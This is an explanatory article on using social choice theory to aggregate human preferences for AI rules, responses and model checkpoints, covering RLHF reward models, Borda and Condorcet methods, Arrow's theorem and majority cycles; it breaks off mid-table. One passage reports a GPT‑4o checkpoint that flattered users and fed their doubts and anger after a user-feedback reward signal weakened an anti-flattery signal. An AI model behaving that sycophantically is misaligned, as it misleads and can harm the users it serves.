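# Choosing AI Behaviour from Human Preferences When the Options Change

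## What is being chosen, and from what data

AI developers use human preferences to decide how their systems should behave. They ask people to compare two answers to the same question, rank several answers, or rate or vote on a proposed rule. They then combine the replies to decide which rule to adopt, which answers to encourage in training, or which version of a model to release. Because people disagree about many of these matters, combining their replies is a collective choice as well as a measurement problem. Such choices are the subject of social choice theory, the mathematical study of how groups turn individual preferences into decisions.

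Classical work in that field starts from a fixed list of options. AI developers seldom have one, because they add, delete and reword rules, generate new answers continually, and replace model versions every few weeks or months. Under many common methods, changing the list can reverse the ranking of two options that stayed on it, even though nobody has changed their mind about either. Such a reversal may be a fault in the method or a sensible reaction to new information. Telling the two apart requires care about what the options are and what people have said about them.

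### Rules, responses and checkpoints

A *candidate*, or option, is anything a developer might choose based on preferences: a written rule, a response or a version of a model. The *option set* is the list of candidates available at a given moment.

A *behaviour specification* is a document of written rules for how an AI system should behave. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, publishes one called the Model Spec, and OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) includes a case where two policies lead to different responses. A user asks for help with a business plan for a tobacco company. OpenAI's rule tells the model to assume good intentions, so the model supplies the plan and notes how heavily governments regulate the industry. A model that first asks the user to justify the venture ethically breaks the rule. Many people would defend the opposite rule, so choosing between them requires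 some way of weighing opinions.

In most training methods, the options are responses. For OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), about 1,000 people in 19 countries each reviewed between 5 and 20 prompts and ranked four responses to each. OpenAI generated three of the responses to cover a spread of realistic opinions, and the fourth came from its model GPT‑4o. One prompt asked whether universal basic income would help the US economy. People could rank only the four responses they were shown, though a language model could have written any number of others.

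A *checkpoint* is a saved version of a model from one point in its training. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company chose between a new checkpoint of GPT‑4o and the one already in service in April 2025. The new checkpoint did well in automated tests and in an A/B test, in which a small number of users received it while OpenAI tracked thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes, side-by-side preferences and usage. Some expert testers thought that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway, found that it flattered users and fed their doubts and anger, and began to withdraw it three days after completing the release. By OpenAI's later judgement, the preference data had favoured the wrong checkpoint.

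Developers could define the options differently. In *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024) consider treating every possible setting of a network's parameters as a candidate, but dismiss this as conceptually intractable. They are more open to choosing among probability distributions over responses. A model that varies its answers to a controversial question can avoid leaving out the same considerations every time, as a single fixed answer would.

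### What the raters supply

Preference data comes in four main forms. In a *pairwise vote*, a rater sees two candidates and picks the better one. A candidate's *win probability* against another is the share of raters who prefer it. A *ranking* orders several candidates, and developers often split it into pairwise votes, so one ranking of four responses becomes six votes. A *rating* gives a single candidate a number. In *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026), participants in OpenAI's study rated written criteria for a good response from −10 to +10. The sign showed whether the model should do the thing or avoid it, and the size showed how much the participant cared. An *agree/disagree vote* also concerns one candidate at a time. Examples include a thumbs-up in ChatGPT and votes on short statements on Polis, the online platform that *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024) used to gather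 public preferences for a written constitution.

These forms record different information. Agree/disagree votes don't show which of two rules a person prefers if they approve of both. Ratings record how strongly people feel, but adding them up assumes that one person's +8 means roughly what another's does. Pairwise votes avoid that assumption but don't record strength of feeling. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, point out that a 50–50 split is equally consistent with a population in which nobody cares and one divided into two halves with strong and opposite views. If each rater supplies only one comparison, no amount of data can distinguish the two cases. Two comparisons per rater can be enough, under fairly mild assumptions about how preferences are structured.

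The things people judge may also differ from the things the developer chooses. Participants in OpenAI's study ranked responses rather than reviewing the Model Spec itself, and OpenAI inferred from their rankings and written justifications which rules they would want. To find disagreements, it had a model rank the same responses according to the Model Spec. People agreed with that ranking about 80% of the time, and the researchers drafted new rules where disagreement was greatest. OpenAI acknowledges that the participants were not then asked whether the drafts matched what they had meant.

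Hitzig and colleagues tested the inference in the other direction, from criteria to responses. They scored new responses by how well each met the crowd's criteria, then compared the scores with fresh rankings. An individual rater preferred the higher-scoring response a little over 60% of the time, where chance would give 50%. The scores matched the crowd's average ordering on about three pairs in four. So the criteria that people endorse predict a crowd's preferences fairly well, but an individual's only weakly. Some of that weakness is unavoidable, since no single score can match raters who disagree with one another.

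### From pairwise votes to a trained model

The usual route from votes to behaviour is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. A model writes two or more responses to a prompt, and raters say which they prefer. The developer then trains a second model, the *reward model*, to give every response a numerical score that fits the votes. To connect scores with votes, developers generally assume the *Bradley–Terry model*, which predicts the win probability of A over B from their scores $r(A)$ and $r(B)$:

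$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \frac{e^{r(A)}}{e^{r(A)} + e^{r(B)}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(A) - r(B))}}$$

The win probability depends only on the difference between the scores. Equal scores give a probability of 0.50, a lead of one point gives 0.73, and a lead of two gives 0.88.

Training adjusts the scores to make a total penalty as small as possible. Each recorded vote contributes

$$\log\left(1 + e^{-(r(\text{preferred}) - r(\text{rejected}))}\right)$$

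which is close to zero when the preferred response is far ahead and grows steadily as it falls behind. Conflicting votes pull the scores in opposite directions. If 60 raters choose A and 40 choose B, and no other comparison bears on the two scores, the penalty is smallest when A leads by about 0.41, the gap at which the formula returns 0.60.

This procedure can't distinguish a rater who made a mistake from one with different values. It treats both as noise around a single underlying level of quality. Halpern and colleagues argue that when people really do disagree, fitting the reward model amounts to implicitly choosing a voting rule.

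After this the reward model stands in for the raters. The language model writes responses, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring responses more probable. A second term in the objective penalises the model for drifting too far from its starting point. If training worked perfectly, the probability of each response $y$ would end up as

$$\pi^{*}(y) \propto \pi_{\text{base}}(y)\, e^{\beta r(y)}$$

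where $\pi_{\text{base}}(y)$ is its probability before this stage and $\beta$ sets how hard the training pushes towards high scores. The size of $\beta$ matters a great deal. Suppose that A and B start out equally probable and that A leads by the 0.41 points of the 60–40 vote. With $\beta = 1$, the trained model produces A and B in the same 60–40 proportion. With $\beta = 10$, it produces A about 58 times as often as B. A modest majority among raters has turned into near-uniform behaviour, and an error in the scores would have grown in the same way.

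Direct Preference Optimization shortens this pipeline by skipping the separate reward model and training the language model directly on the votes. Constitutional AI uses a set of written rules. A language model judges which of two responses better fits some of those rules, and its judgements become the training data for the reward model. Commercial developers also combine several reward signals. OpenAI lists correctness, helpfulness, safety, agreement with the Model Spec and whether users like the answer. Its April 2025 update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes, and the company believes that this and other changes together weakened the main signal, which had limited flattery. Each change had looked beneficial when the company tested it alone.

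### How this differs from an election

*Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF* (Dai and Fleisig, 2024) sets out how RLHF differs from an election. An election has a fixed, finite list of candidates, and theorists commonly assume that every voter ranks all of them. In RLHF the possible responses are endless, each rater compares a few, and there is no guarantee about which raters see which responses or that the raters represent the wider population. An election has to pick a winner, while RLHF has to produce a function that can score any response, including ones that no rater has seen.

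A thousand responses to a single prompt form 499,500 pairs, and a developer will collect votes on only a tiny fraction of them. The reward model therefore scores a typical response by its resemblance to responses that raters compared. It also has to generalize from the prompts in the data to new prompts, and from the raters who took part to everyone else.

One result is that the option set may differ from the *comparison pool*, which consists of the candidates, with their frequencies, from which the developer draws pairs to show raters. In an election, the two lists are the same. But a pool collected from last year's model contains that model's phrasing and mistakes, while the model in training chooses among responses it can write now.

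Written rules and checkpoints are closer to the electoral case, since a developer can list them and people can in principle judge each one. But the data is often spread unevenly across them. In the study by Hitzig and colleagues, participants rated six ready-made criteria per prompt and could add their own. Other participants never saw these additions, so each one entered the option set with only its author's rating.

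### How an option set changes

The simplest change is the addition of a new option. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* list the introduction of the model GPT‑5.6 Sol in ChatGPT in July 2026 and a revision of the Model Spec on 18 August 2026 that added a section headed "Be clear about capabilities and limits". Withdrawals are as common. The same revision removed guidance written for older models, and OpenAI took its GPT‑5.1 models out of ChatGPT in March 2026. In June 2025 it rolled back a version of its o4‑mini model less than a week after deploying it, because monitoring tools had detected more flagged content.

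A *near-copy* is a new candidate that hardly differs from an existing one. Language models produce many of these because their sampled responses tend to cluster around a few substantive answers, varying in phrasing, order and length. The number of variants of an answer reflects the sampling more than anyone's preferences. Checkpoints can also be near-copies. For example, OpenAI updated GPT‑5.3 Instant on 16 March 2026, thirteen days after the previous update, to improve its tone and reduce teaser-style phrases.

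Developers also split and merge rules. Until September 2025, the Model Spec gave two levels of instruction, Platform and System, the same authority. OpenAI then renamed the Platform level "Root" and placed it above System, splitting one tier of authority into two. Researchers on the CoVal project merged criteria that repeated the same idea, adjusted the scores, and kept up to four compatible criteria for each prompt.

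Rewording is the hardest change to classify. When OpenAI turned public input into proposals for the Model Spec, it separated clarifications, which make an existing principle easier to read correctly, from changes of principle. The old votes still apply if a new wording expresses the same rule, but if the rule is different, the developer has withdrawn one candidate and introduced another that nobody has judged yet. Which has happened is a matter of judgement, and people who voted on the old text may disagree with the developer.

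### One hundred raters and three rules

To follow such changes exactly, suppose a developer must choose one of three rules for requests like the one about universal basic income. All three resemble criteria in the CoVal data, but the numbers of raters are invented.

- **A:** give the arguments on both sides and leave the conclusion to the user.
- **B:** give the arguments on both sides, then say which way the evidence points.
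- **C:** take a clear stance and argue for it.

One hundred raters rank the rules as follows.

| Raters | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55 | A | B | C |
| 35 | B | C | A |
| 5 | C | A | B |
| 5 | C | B | A |

The probability that one rule beats another is the share of raters who rank it higher. A beats B with probability 0.60, because the 55 raters in the top row and the 5 who rank C, A, B all put A above B. B beats C with probability 0.90, and A beats C with probability 0.55.

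A *Condorcet winner* is a candidate that a majority prefers to each of the others, taken one at a time. Here it is A. Some sets of rankings have no Condorcet winner, because majorities can prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, a pattern called a *majority cycle*.

The *Borda score* of a candidate is its average win probability against the comparison pool. If each rule meets the other two equally often, the scores are:

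- A: (0.60 + 0.55) / 2 = 0.575
- B: (0.40 + 0.90) / 2 = 0.65
- C: (0.45 + 0.10) / 2 = 0.275

The traditional Borda count gives two points for a first place, one for a second and none for a third. The totals are 115, 130 and 55 points, which give the same order. B comes first, although 60 of the 100 raters prefer A to B.

The two standards diverge because the Condorcet test depends only on whether a candidate wins each contest, while the Borda score also depends on the margins. B's large win over C outweighs its loss to A. The difference is also visible in the rankings, where 40 raters put A last and only 5 put B last. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Voting Methods* gives another example, with 21 voters, in which one candidate beats every rival head to head but gets 38 Borda points, while another gets 44. Borda and Condorcet were already arguing in the eighteenth century over which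 of the two candidates should win in such cases, and theorists still disagree.

The Bradley–Terry formula also cannot fit this example. Under the formula, odds multiply along a chain. A beats B at odds of 3 to 2 and B beats C at 9 to 1, so A should beat C at 13.5 to 1, a win probability of 0.93. Among the raters, it was 0.55. No set of scores can reproduce all three results, so a reward model trained on these votes can only approximate them. Halpern and colleagues show that, under idealised conditions, such a model ranks candidates by their Borda scores, so training would favour B.

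## What consistency means when options are added or removed

Under Borda scoring, the hundred raters in the last example choose B. Suppose the developer drops rule C, perhaps because its lawyers object to a model that takes sides on public policy. With two rules left, each rule's Borda score is its win probability against the other, so A scores 0.60 and B scores 0.40. The winner has switched from B to A, even though no rater changed their mind and the developer removed only the lowest-scoring rule.

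People often describe such a switch as a failure of "independence of irrelevant alternatives", but that name covers several conditions, and a method can meet one while breaking another. Some of these conditions hold opinions fixed and compare the choices from a longer and a shorter list. The condition that the economist Kenneth Arrow made famous holds the list fixed and compares the results of different opinions. Luce's axiom, which concerns the odds of people picking one option over another, often goes by the same name. Clone independence is narrower than any of these because it concerns only near-duplicates.

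Let $S$ be the set of options available at a given time, and let $C(S)$ be the option or options that a method selects from it. The method must select at least one option, and if it selects several, they tie. A *profile* is the full list of everyone's rankings, such as the table of one hundred raters.

### Withdrawing an option

Borda scoring has just broken *contraction consistency*. For any option $x$ and any sets $T \subseteq S$ with $x$ in $T$, this condition requires that

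$$x \in C(S) \;\Rightarrow\; x \in C(T)$$

Consistency requires that an option that wins from a long list also win from any shorter list that includes it. Borda violates this when it selects B from {A, B, C} but A from {A, B}. Without C, B no longer has the 90–10 win that outweighed its loss to A.

Economists call this condition property α, Amartya Sen's name for it, or Chernoff's condition, after the statistician Herman Chernoff. John Nash used a version in his 1950 theory of bargaining, where the outcome is always a single agreement. In his version, bargainers must reach the same agreement if some of the other possibilities are removed. Nash's version and property α are equivalent for methods that always produce one winner. Property α is less strict when ties are possible, because it allows A to win alone from {A, B, C} and then tie with B after C is removed.

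The condition also means that an option that loses in a short list can't win after more options are added. So when a developer adds a rule, a single-winner method that meets the condition must either keep the old winner or pick the new rule. But if the developer withdraws the winning rule, its earlier win doesn't restrict which of the others should replace it.

### Changing opinions about a third option

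Arrow's independence applies to methods that turn a profile into a *social ordering*, a ranking of all the options from best to worst, perhaps with ties. Write $R_i$ for person $i$'s ranking and $f(R)$ for the social ordering that the method derives from everyone's rankings. A vertical bar followed by a pair of options keeps only the part of a ranking that concerns that pair. In the form given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014), the condition is that for any two profiles $R$ and $R^*$ and any options $x$ and $y$,

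$$R_i|_{\{x,y\}} = R^{*}_i|_{\{x,y\}} \text{ for every } i \;\Rightarrow\; f(R)|_{\{x,y\}} = f(R^{*})|_{\{x,y\}}$$

If each person ranks $x$ against $y$ the same way in both profiles, the group must too, even if people's rankings of other options change from one profile to the other.

Borda scoring breaks this condition if C is put back on the list and the 35 raters who ranked the rules B, C, A now rank them B, A, C. All 35 still rank B above A, so A still beats B by 60 to 40. But A now beats C by 90 to 10 instead of 55 to 45, and the scores change as follows.

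| Rule | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.575 | 0.75 |
| B | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| C | 0.275 | 0.10 |

A overtakes B, though nobody has reconsidered A against B and no option has come or gone.

The same sensitivity gives voters a reason to misreport their preferences. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, three voters rank four candidates, and B leads A by 11 Borda points to 10. If the voter who ranks A first and B second moves B to last place, B drops to 9 points and A wins.

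Majority voting on pairs satisfies Arrow's independence condition because whether A beats B depends only on how many people prefer each option to the other. The condition restricts only which preferences may affect a comparison, so a developer who ranks B above C because C carries a legal risk, whatever the raters think, does not violate it.

### Keeping old scores or recalculating them

The difference between contraction consistency and Arrow's independence is clearest when two developers both use Borda scores but treat withdrawals differently. One developer calculates the scores once, from {A, B, C}, and whenever a rule is withdrawn, picks the remaining rule with the highest original score. This can never break contraction consistency, because the top scorer on a list is still the top scorer on any shorter list that includes it. But the scores still depend on what raters think of C, so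 A and B still switch places when the 35 raters change their minds.

The other developer recalculates the scores after every withdrawal. This breaks contraction consistency, as the switch from B to A showed. But the choice from {A, B} depends only on how people rank A and B, because no other comparison enters the calculation.

That second property closely resembles the condition Arrow first wrote. He stated independence in terms of choices, requiring the choice from $S$ to be the same in two profiles if each person ranks the members of $S$ the same way in both. The pairwise version is a later simplification that became standard. Applying Arrow's condition alone leads to the opposite verdict on the two developers from applying contraction consistency.

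| Method | Contraction consistency | Choice from a set depends only on rankings of its members |
|---|---|---|
| Borda scores kept from {A, B, C} | Meets it | Breaks it |
| Borda scores recalculated for each set | Breaks it | Meets it |

Another reason Arrow's framework excludes recalculated scores is that he required the choices from every subset to come from one social ordering of the full list. No single ordering can rank B first among A, B and C and also rank A above B.

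Arrow contributed to the confusion between the conditions. To motivate independence, he imagined that a candidate dies after the votes are in, and argued that the choice among the survivors should not depend on anyone's view of the dead candidate. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that only the list of candidates changes in this story, not anyone's preferences. Bengt Hansson argued in 1973 that Arrow had confused his condition with a different one. Georges Bordes and Nicolaus Tideman later defended Arrow.

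Suppose C is the dead candidate in Arrow's story. On one reading, removing a loser should not change the winner, so B should still win. On another, the developer should discard every judgement about C and use only those that remain, so A wins by 60 to 40. Both readings seem to treat C as irrelevant, but they lead to different winners.

### Adding options and choosing in batches

Other conditions concern what happens when lists grow or when a developer chooses in stages. Sen's property γ is one form of *expansion consistency*:

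$$x \in C(S) \text{ and } x \in C(T) \;\Rightarrow\; x \in C(S \cup T)$$

Property γ requires an option that wins from two lists to also win from the combined list. Recalculated Borda scores violate this too, because A wins from {A, B} and from {A, C} but not from {A, B, C}. Any method that follows the majority on pairs and satisfies property γ must select the Condorcet winner when there is one, possibly in a tie. This is because the Condorcet winner wins every pair it belongs to, and those pairs together make up the whole list.

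Sen's property β is an expansion condition about ties. If a method selects both $x$ and $y$ from a short list, it must select both or neither when options are added to that list. Suppose a cautious developer treats two rules as tied unless at least two-thirds of raters prefer one of them, and keeps every rule that no other rule on the list beats. In the original table, A ties with B and with C, while B beats C by 90 to 10. The developer therefore keeps both A and C from {A, C}, but keeps A and drops C from {A, B, C}. This breaks property β, even though it is a reasonable way to choose.

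*Path independence* concerns choosing in stages. A developer with several hundred proposed rules might sort them by topic, choose the best within each topic, and then choose among those winners. Plott (1973) analysed this divide-and-conquer procedure and characterised the choice functions for which it is safe. The condition is that for any two lists,

$$C(S \cup T) = C\big(C(S) \cup C(T)\big)$$

Choosing within batches and then among the winners must give the same result as choosing from everything at once. Recalculated Borda scores fail this test. If the developer compares two of the three rules first, then compares the winner with the third, A wins whichever pair goes first, even though B wins when all three are compared at once.

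Path independence implies contraction consistency. Suppose $x$ wins from $S$, and $T$ is a shorter list drawn from $S$ that contains $x$. Split $S$ into $T$ and the remaining options. By path independence, every winner from $S$ also wins from one of these two parts. Since $x$ is not among the remaining options, it wins from $T$.

For methods that always name a single winner, the converse also holds. If $x$ wins from the combined list, contraction consistency requires it to win in any batch that contains it, and then in the final round. A single-winner method that satisfies contraction consistency must in effect pick the highest available option from one fixed ranking of all the options.

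When ties are allowed, a method can meet some of the conditions without meeting the others. For example, a developer might give every rule a fixed score and always shortlist the top two. This method is path independent, because shortlisting in batches and then choosing the best two of the batch winners gives the best two overall. However, it breaks property γ, because the third-best rule makes the shortlist when it faces only the best rule or only the second-best, but not when all three are present.

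| A method that meets | also meets | but may break |
|---|---|---|
| Path independence | Property α | Properties β and γ |
| Properties α and γ | None of the others | Property β and path independence |
| Properties α and β | Property γ and path independence | None of these conditions |

The last two rows have a simple interpretation. Brandt and Harrenstein (2009), in *Set-Rationalizable Choice and Self-Stability*, credit Sen with showing that a method meets both properties α and γ exactly when it chooses according to fixed comparisons between pairs of options. These comparisons need not form a ranking. In the cautious developer's version, for example, A ties with both B and C, but B beats C. If a method meets properties α and β, the comparisons do form a ranking, with ties allowed.

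None of these conditions implies Arrow's independence. They compare choices from different lists under one set of opinions. Any ranking that stays fixed while the list changes satisfies them all, however the developer arrived at it.

### Arrow's theorem

Arrow asked whether any method of turning individual rankings into a social ordering could meet certain modest-looking requirements. The modern version of these requirements has five.

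- *Unrestricted domain*: the method gives a result for every possible combination of individual rankings, including rankings with ties.
- *Social ordering*: the result always ranks the options from best to worst, perhaps with ties, and never contains a cycle.
- *Weak Pareto*: if everyone strictly prefers $x$ to $y$, the social ordering puts $x$ above $y$.
- *Non-dictatorship*: there is no one person whose strict preferences the social ordering follows in every profile.
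- *Arrow's independence*, as defined above.

By Arrow's theorem, no method meets all five conditions when there are finitely many people and three or more options. Majority voting on pairs fails social ordering, because majorities can prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. Borda scoring fails independence. Copying one person's ranking meets every condition except non-dictatorship.

Requiring a social ordering implies contraction consistency, even though contraction consistency is not on the list. A method that ranks all the options and always picks the highest-ranked ones available satisfies properties α, β and γ and path independence. In the second edition of his book, Arrow argued that social preferences should be transitive so that the final choice would not depend on the path taken to it, an idea that Plott later made precise. Plott also showed that path independence doesn't need a full ordering.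 It is enough for strict preference to be transitive, even if ties are not.

The theorem applies to reward models because their scores always put the responses in order. If a training method starts from complete rankings of a finite set of responses, can handle any pattern of disagreement, respects unanimous preferences and has no dictator, it must break Arrow's independence. Collecting more votes won't help, because the theorem already assumes that everyone's full ranking is known.

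### What the theorem does not cover

Arrow's theorem assumes a fixed list of options and a fixed group of people, so it isn't directly about adding or removing rules. "Unrestricted domain" refers to the variety of opinions people might hold about one list, and the condition can hold even when that list has only two options. The theorem is still relevant to changing lists because, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy argues, if no method is satisfactory for a single fixed list, presumably none is satisfactory for a series of different ones.

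It also does not apply when opinions follow a suitable pattern. The three rules can be placed on a line in the order A, B, C, according to how far the model commits itself. A rater's preferences are *single-peaked* if the rater has a favourite point on the line and likes rules less the further they lie from it on either side. The economist Duncan Black proved in 1948 that if everyone's preferences are single-peaked along the same line and the number of voters is odd, pairwise majorities always produce an ordering, with the median voter's favourite first.

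In the original table, 95 of the 100 raters fit this pattern. The other five rank the rules C, A, B, because they like both ends better than the middle. Christian List and colleagues found in 2013 that deliberation sometimes brings people closer to such a pattern, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. But a developer can't count on this, because rules about tone, honesty and political balance don't obviously lie along one line.

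Another way to avoid Arrow's impossibility result is to collect grades instead of rankings. Arrow's framework uses only rankings, so it can't take into account that a rater thinks A is excellent and B merely acceptable. If people grade each rule on a shared scale, a method can rank the rules by their *median grade*, the middle grade when all the grades for a rule are in order. With an odd number of people, this method meets all five conditions once they are restated for grades. Each rule's median depends only on that rule's grades, so adding, removing or regrading C can't change the order of A and B as long as the raters don't change their grades for A and B.

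Grading avoids Arrow's impossibility only if people mean roughly the same thing by the same grade. Michael Morreau showed in 2016 that if people's thresholds for awarding grades can differ widely, grades carry no more information than rankings, and an impossibility closely related to Arrow's applies. Sen proved that numerical measures of strength of preference don't avoid Arrow's impossibility either, unless one person's strength of preference can be compared with another's. The same condition applies to the numerical ratings in the CoVal data.

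Relaxing the demand for a full ordering is less promising. The philosopher Allan Gibbard showed in 1969 that if a developer requires transitivity only for strict social preferences and keeps Arrow's other conditions, some group of people must form an oligarchy. Society strictly prefers whatever all the oligarchs strictly prefer, and each oligarch can veto any strict social preference that runs against their own. With a panel of a thousand raters, the developer would have to either give a few of them special power or give everyone a veto, which would leave almost every contested question tied. Sen (1993) extended Arrow's theorem without requiring any internal consistency of social choice, so giving up contraction consistency does not guarantee an escape from Arrow's problem.

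### A majority cycle

In the original table, A beats both other rules, so a developer who compares rules in pairs will eventually end up with A. With a different set of a hundred raters, every rule loses to at least one of the others, so the comparisons never settle on one rule.

| Raters | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35 | A | B | C |
| 33 | B | C | A |
| 32 | C | A | B |

A beats B by 67 to 33, because the raters in the top and bottom rows prefer it. B beats C by 68 to 32, and C beats A by 65 to 35. Each rater's ranking is coherent, but together the rankings produce a majority cycle, a pattern that Condorcet described in 1785.

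No ordering of the three rules along a line makes all these raters' preferences single-peaked. A rater with single-peaked preferences never ranks the middle option last, but each rule comes last for about a third of the raters, so none of the rules can be in the middle.

Suppose the developer adopts one rule, puts each new proposal to a vote against the current rule, and keeps the winner. The outcome can then depend on the order in which the proposals arrive.

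| Order of arrival | First vote | Second vote | Final rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C or B, A, C | A beats B | C beats A | C |
| A, C, B or C, A, B | C beats A | B beats C | B |
| B, C, A or C, B, A | B beats C | A beats B | A |

The last rule added always wins, because it beats whichever rule won the first vote. With the original hundred raters, the order would make no difference, since A would win every vote once it was added.

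If a company tests each new checkpoint only against the version already in service, and preferences among checkpoints form a cycle, each release could win its test by about two to one, yet after three releases users could be back with the original model. Large majorities at each step would therefore not be evidence of progress over the whole sequence.

In a cycle of three options, the majorities can't all exceed two-thirds. Any one ranking can satisfy at most two of the three statements "A over B", "B over C" and "C over A", so the three percentages add up to at most 200, as 67, 68 and 65 do. Longer cycles allow larger majorities. If there are ten options and raters are divided equally among the ten rotations of a single ranking, each option beats the next by 90 to 10, and the tenth beats the first by the same margin.

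A single-winner method that follows the majority on pairs must break contraction consistency with these raters. It selects A from {A, B}, B from {B, C} and C from {A, C}. Whichever option it selects from {A, B, C}, it rejects that same option in one of the pairs.

- If it selects A, contraction consistency requires A to win from {A, C}, but C does.
- If it selects B, contraction consistency requires B to win from {A, B}, but A does.
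- If it selects C, contraction consistency requires C to win from {B, C}, but B does.

Changing how the three-way contest is scored can't avoid this, because the argument covers every possible winner. Declaring a three-way tie doesn't help either, because property α would then require each rule to win both of its pairs, and each loses one. Brandt and Harrenstein respond to such difficulties by treating the selected set as a single object of preference. On that view, a method that selects {A, B, C} has chosen the three together, and that choice is no longer available once one is removed. This restores a kind of consistency, but a developer who needs one rule still has to break the tie.

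Another response is to require more than a bare majority. Under the cautious developer's two-thirds rule, A beats B and B beats C, but A and C tie because C's 65 votes fall short. Only A is then unbeaten. This method satisfies both property α and property γ, but it is not path independent. If A first meets B, and A then meets C, the result is a tie between A and C, whereas choosing from all three at once gives A alone.

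*Theoretical Tensions in RLHF* (Xiao, Shi and colleagues, 2025) explains that a Bradley–Terry reward model can't represent the cycle, because A's score would have to exceed B's, B's exceed C's, and C's exceed A's. With equal numbers of votes on each pair, the best-fitting scores for this example are almost identical. They predict that A beats C with a probability of about 0.52, although only 35 of the 100 raters prefer A to C. Someone who looked only at the scores might conclude that people barely distinguish between the three rules, when every pair produces a majority of about two to one.

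### How often majorities cycle

How much this matters in practice depends on how often such cycles arise, and the theoretical answer for language models is alarming. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) gives a lower bound on the chance that at least one cycle exists among $n$ responses when three or more raters rank them:

$$P(\text{some cycle}) \geq 1 - c_1 e^{-c_2 n}$$

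Here $c_1$ and $c_2$ are positive constants, so the chance approaches certainty as the number of responses grows.

When raters rank responses at random, their majority preferences are more likely to contain a cycle if there are more responses. Suppose three raters rank three responses, with all six orders equally likely. A cycle appears only when the raters hold the three rotations of one order, such as ABC, BCA and CAB. This happens in 12 of the 216 combinations of rankings, or one in 18. If the raters instead rank 100 responses at random, we can divide 99 of them into 33 separate groups of three. The probability that no group contains a cycle is $(17/18)^{33}$, or about 0.15, so the chance of a cycle somewhere among the 100 responses is at least about 85%.

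The general bound can be much weaker than this for realistic numbers of responses. One step of the proof divides the responses into groups of four and relies on a chance of only 1 in 2,304 that a given group forms a cycle. For 1,000 responses, that step guarantees only about a 10% chance of at least one cycle, though the true chance under the same assumptions may be far higher.

The bound's assumptions matter more than its constants. The proof multiplies the probabilities for separate groups, which is valid only if cycles in different groups are independent, but real raters apply the same standards to every group. If nearly everyone prefers correct answers and clear writing, their rankings will resemble one another far more than random rankings do, and cycles will be rarer. The bound also counts cycles anywhere on the list. Three bad responses that beat one another in a circle prevent the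 Bradley–Terry model from fitting perfectly, but they don't affect which response wins if a better one beats all three.

*Beyond Arrow* (2026) counts how often majority cycles occur when the voters are measurements of model performance. It uses results from HELM, a public collection of language model evaluations, on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. The candidates are models, and the six measurements are accuracy, running time, length in bytes, number of output tokens and two measures based on the probabilities that a model assigns to text. For each subject, the researchers took every set of three measurements and looked for three models that formed a majority cycle. Each measurement counted as a vote for the model that did better on it, and near-ties counted as abstentions. The researchers found at least one cycle in 51 of the 57 subjects.

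That figure doesn't transfer to human raters. Six measurements give 20 possible panels of three, and a subject counted as cyclic if any one panel produced a cycle among any three models, so it was easy for a subject to qualify. Speed and accuracy may also conflict more than two people's opinions of the same answer do. The result is more relevant to a developer who compares checkpoints by counting how many measurements favour each one, since this evidence suggests those comparisons could easily form a cycle.

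The way developers collect preferences can hide cycles in a group's preferences or create them. Xiao and colleagues note that some public datasets contain only two responses per prompt, which makes cycles impossible. They also cite a 2022 account of OpenAI's methods in which raters ranked between four and nine responses at a time. If one person ranks all the responses to a prompt, the data for that prompt can't contain a cycle, however much the wider population disagrees.

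When different people judge each pair, the opposite error becomes possible, and the answers can form a cycle that doesn't exist in the population. The majorities among the original hundred raters do not cycle. But if one rater is chosen at random for each pair of rules, the answers will be A over B, B over C and C over A with probability 0.60 × 0.90 × 0.45, or about 0.24. They will form the reverse cycle with probability 0.40 × 0.10 × 0.55, or about 0.02. More than a quarter of such samples would therefore contain a cycle.

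To count majority cycles, a researcher needs many people to judge the same three or more responses, with enough votes on each pair to tell a real majority from chance. The CoVal data, in which groups of participants ranked the same four responses to a prompt, roughly meets these requirements. A researcher could directly check the four possible sets of three responses to each prompt for cycles, although narrow majorities would leave some cases in doubt.

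## Why a trained reward depends on the responses compared

The hundred raters in the first example prefer A to B by 60 to 40, yet a reward model fitted to their votes gives B the higher score. If the developer shows the same raters the three rules in different proportions, the reward model can score A higher, even though the raters vote in the same way.

### Matching average win rates

Suppose the developer has unlimited data, and so knows the true win probability for every pair. Suppose also that each response gets its own score, which training can move without affecting any other score. The developer draws both members of each pair independently from a comparison pool in which response $y$ has frequency $D(y)$. Training then minimises the average penalty

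$$L(r) = -\sum_{y,z} D(y)\,D(z)\,P(y \succ z)\,\log \sigma\big(r(y)-r(z)\big)$$

Here $P(y \succ z)$ is the share of raters who prefer $y$ to $z$, and $\sigma(t) = 1/(1+e^{-t})$ is the win probability that the Bradley–Terry formula gives for a lead of $t$ points.

Raising $r(y)$ lowers the penalty on the votes that $y$ won and increases it on the votes that $y$ lost. The two effects together give the derivative

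$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial r(y)} = D(y)\sum_z D(z)\Big[\sigma\big(r(y)-r(z)\big) - P(y \succ z)\Big]$$

At the minimum this is zero for every response in the pool, so

$$\sum_z D(z)\,P(y \succ z) = \sum_z D(z)\,\sigma\big(r(y)-r(z)\big)$$

The left side is $y$'s Borda score, its actual average win rate against the pool. The right side is the average win rate that the fitted scores predict. Training makes these two averages equal for each response, even where the fitted scores get the win rates for individual pairs wrong.

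Let $f(t) = \sum_z D(z)\,\sigma(t - r(z))$, which is the same function for every response and always increases with $t$. By the equation above, $y$'s Borda score equals $f(r(y))$, so a response with a higher Borda score also has a higher reward.

With the three rules equally common in the pool, the best-fitting scores for the hundred raters are about 0.86 for A, 1.08 for B and 0 for C.

| Comparison | Share of raters | Prediction from the scores |
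|---|---|---|
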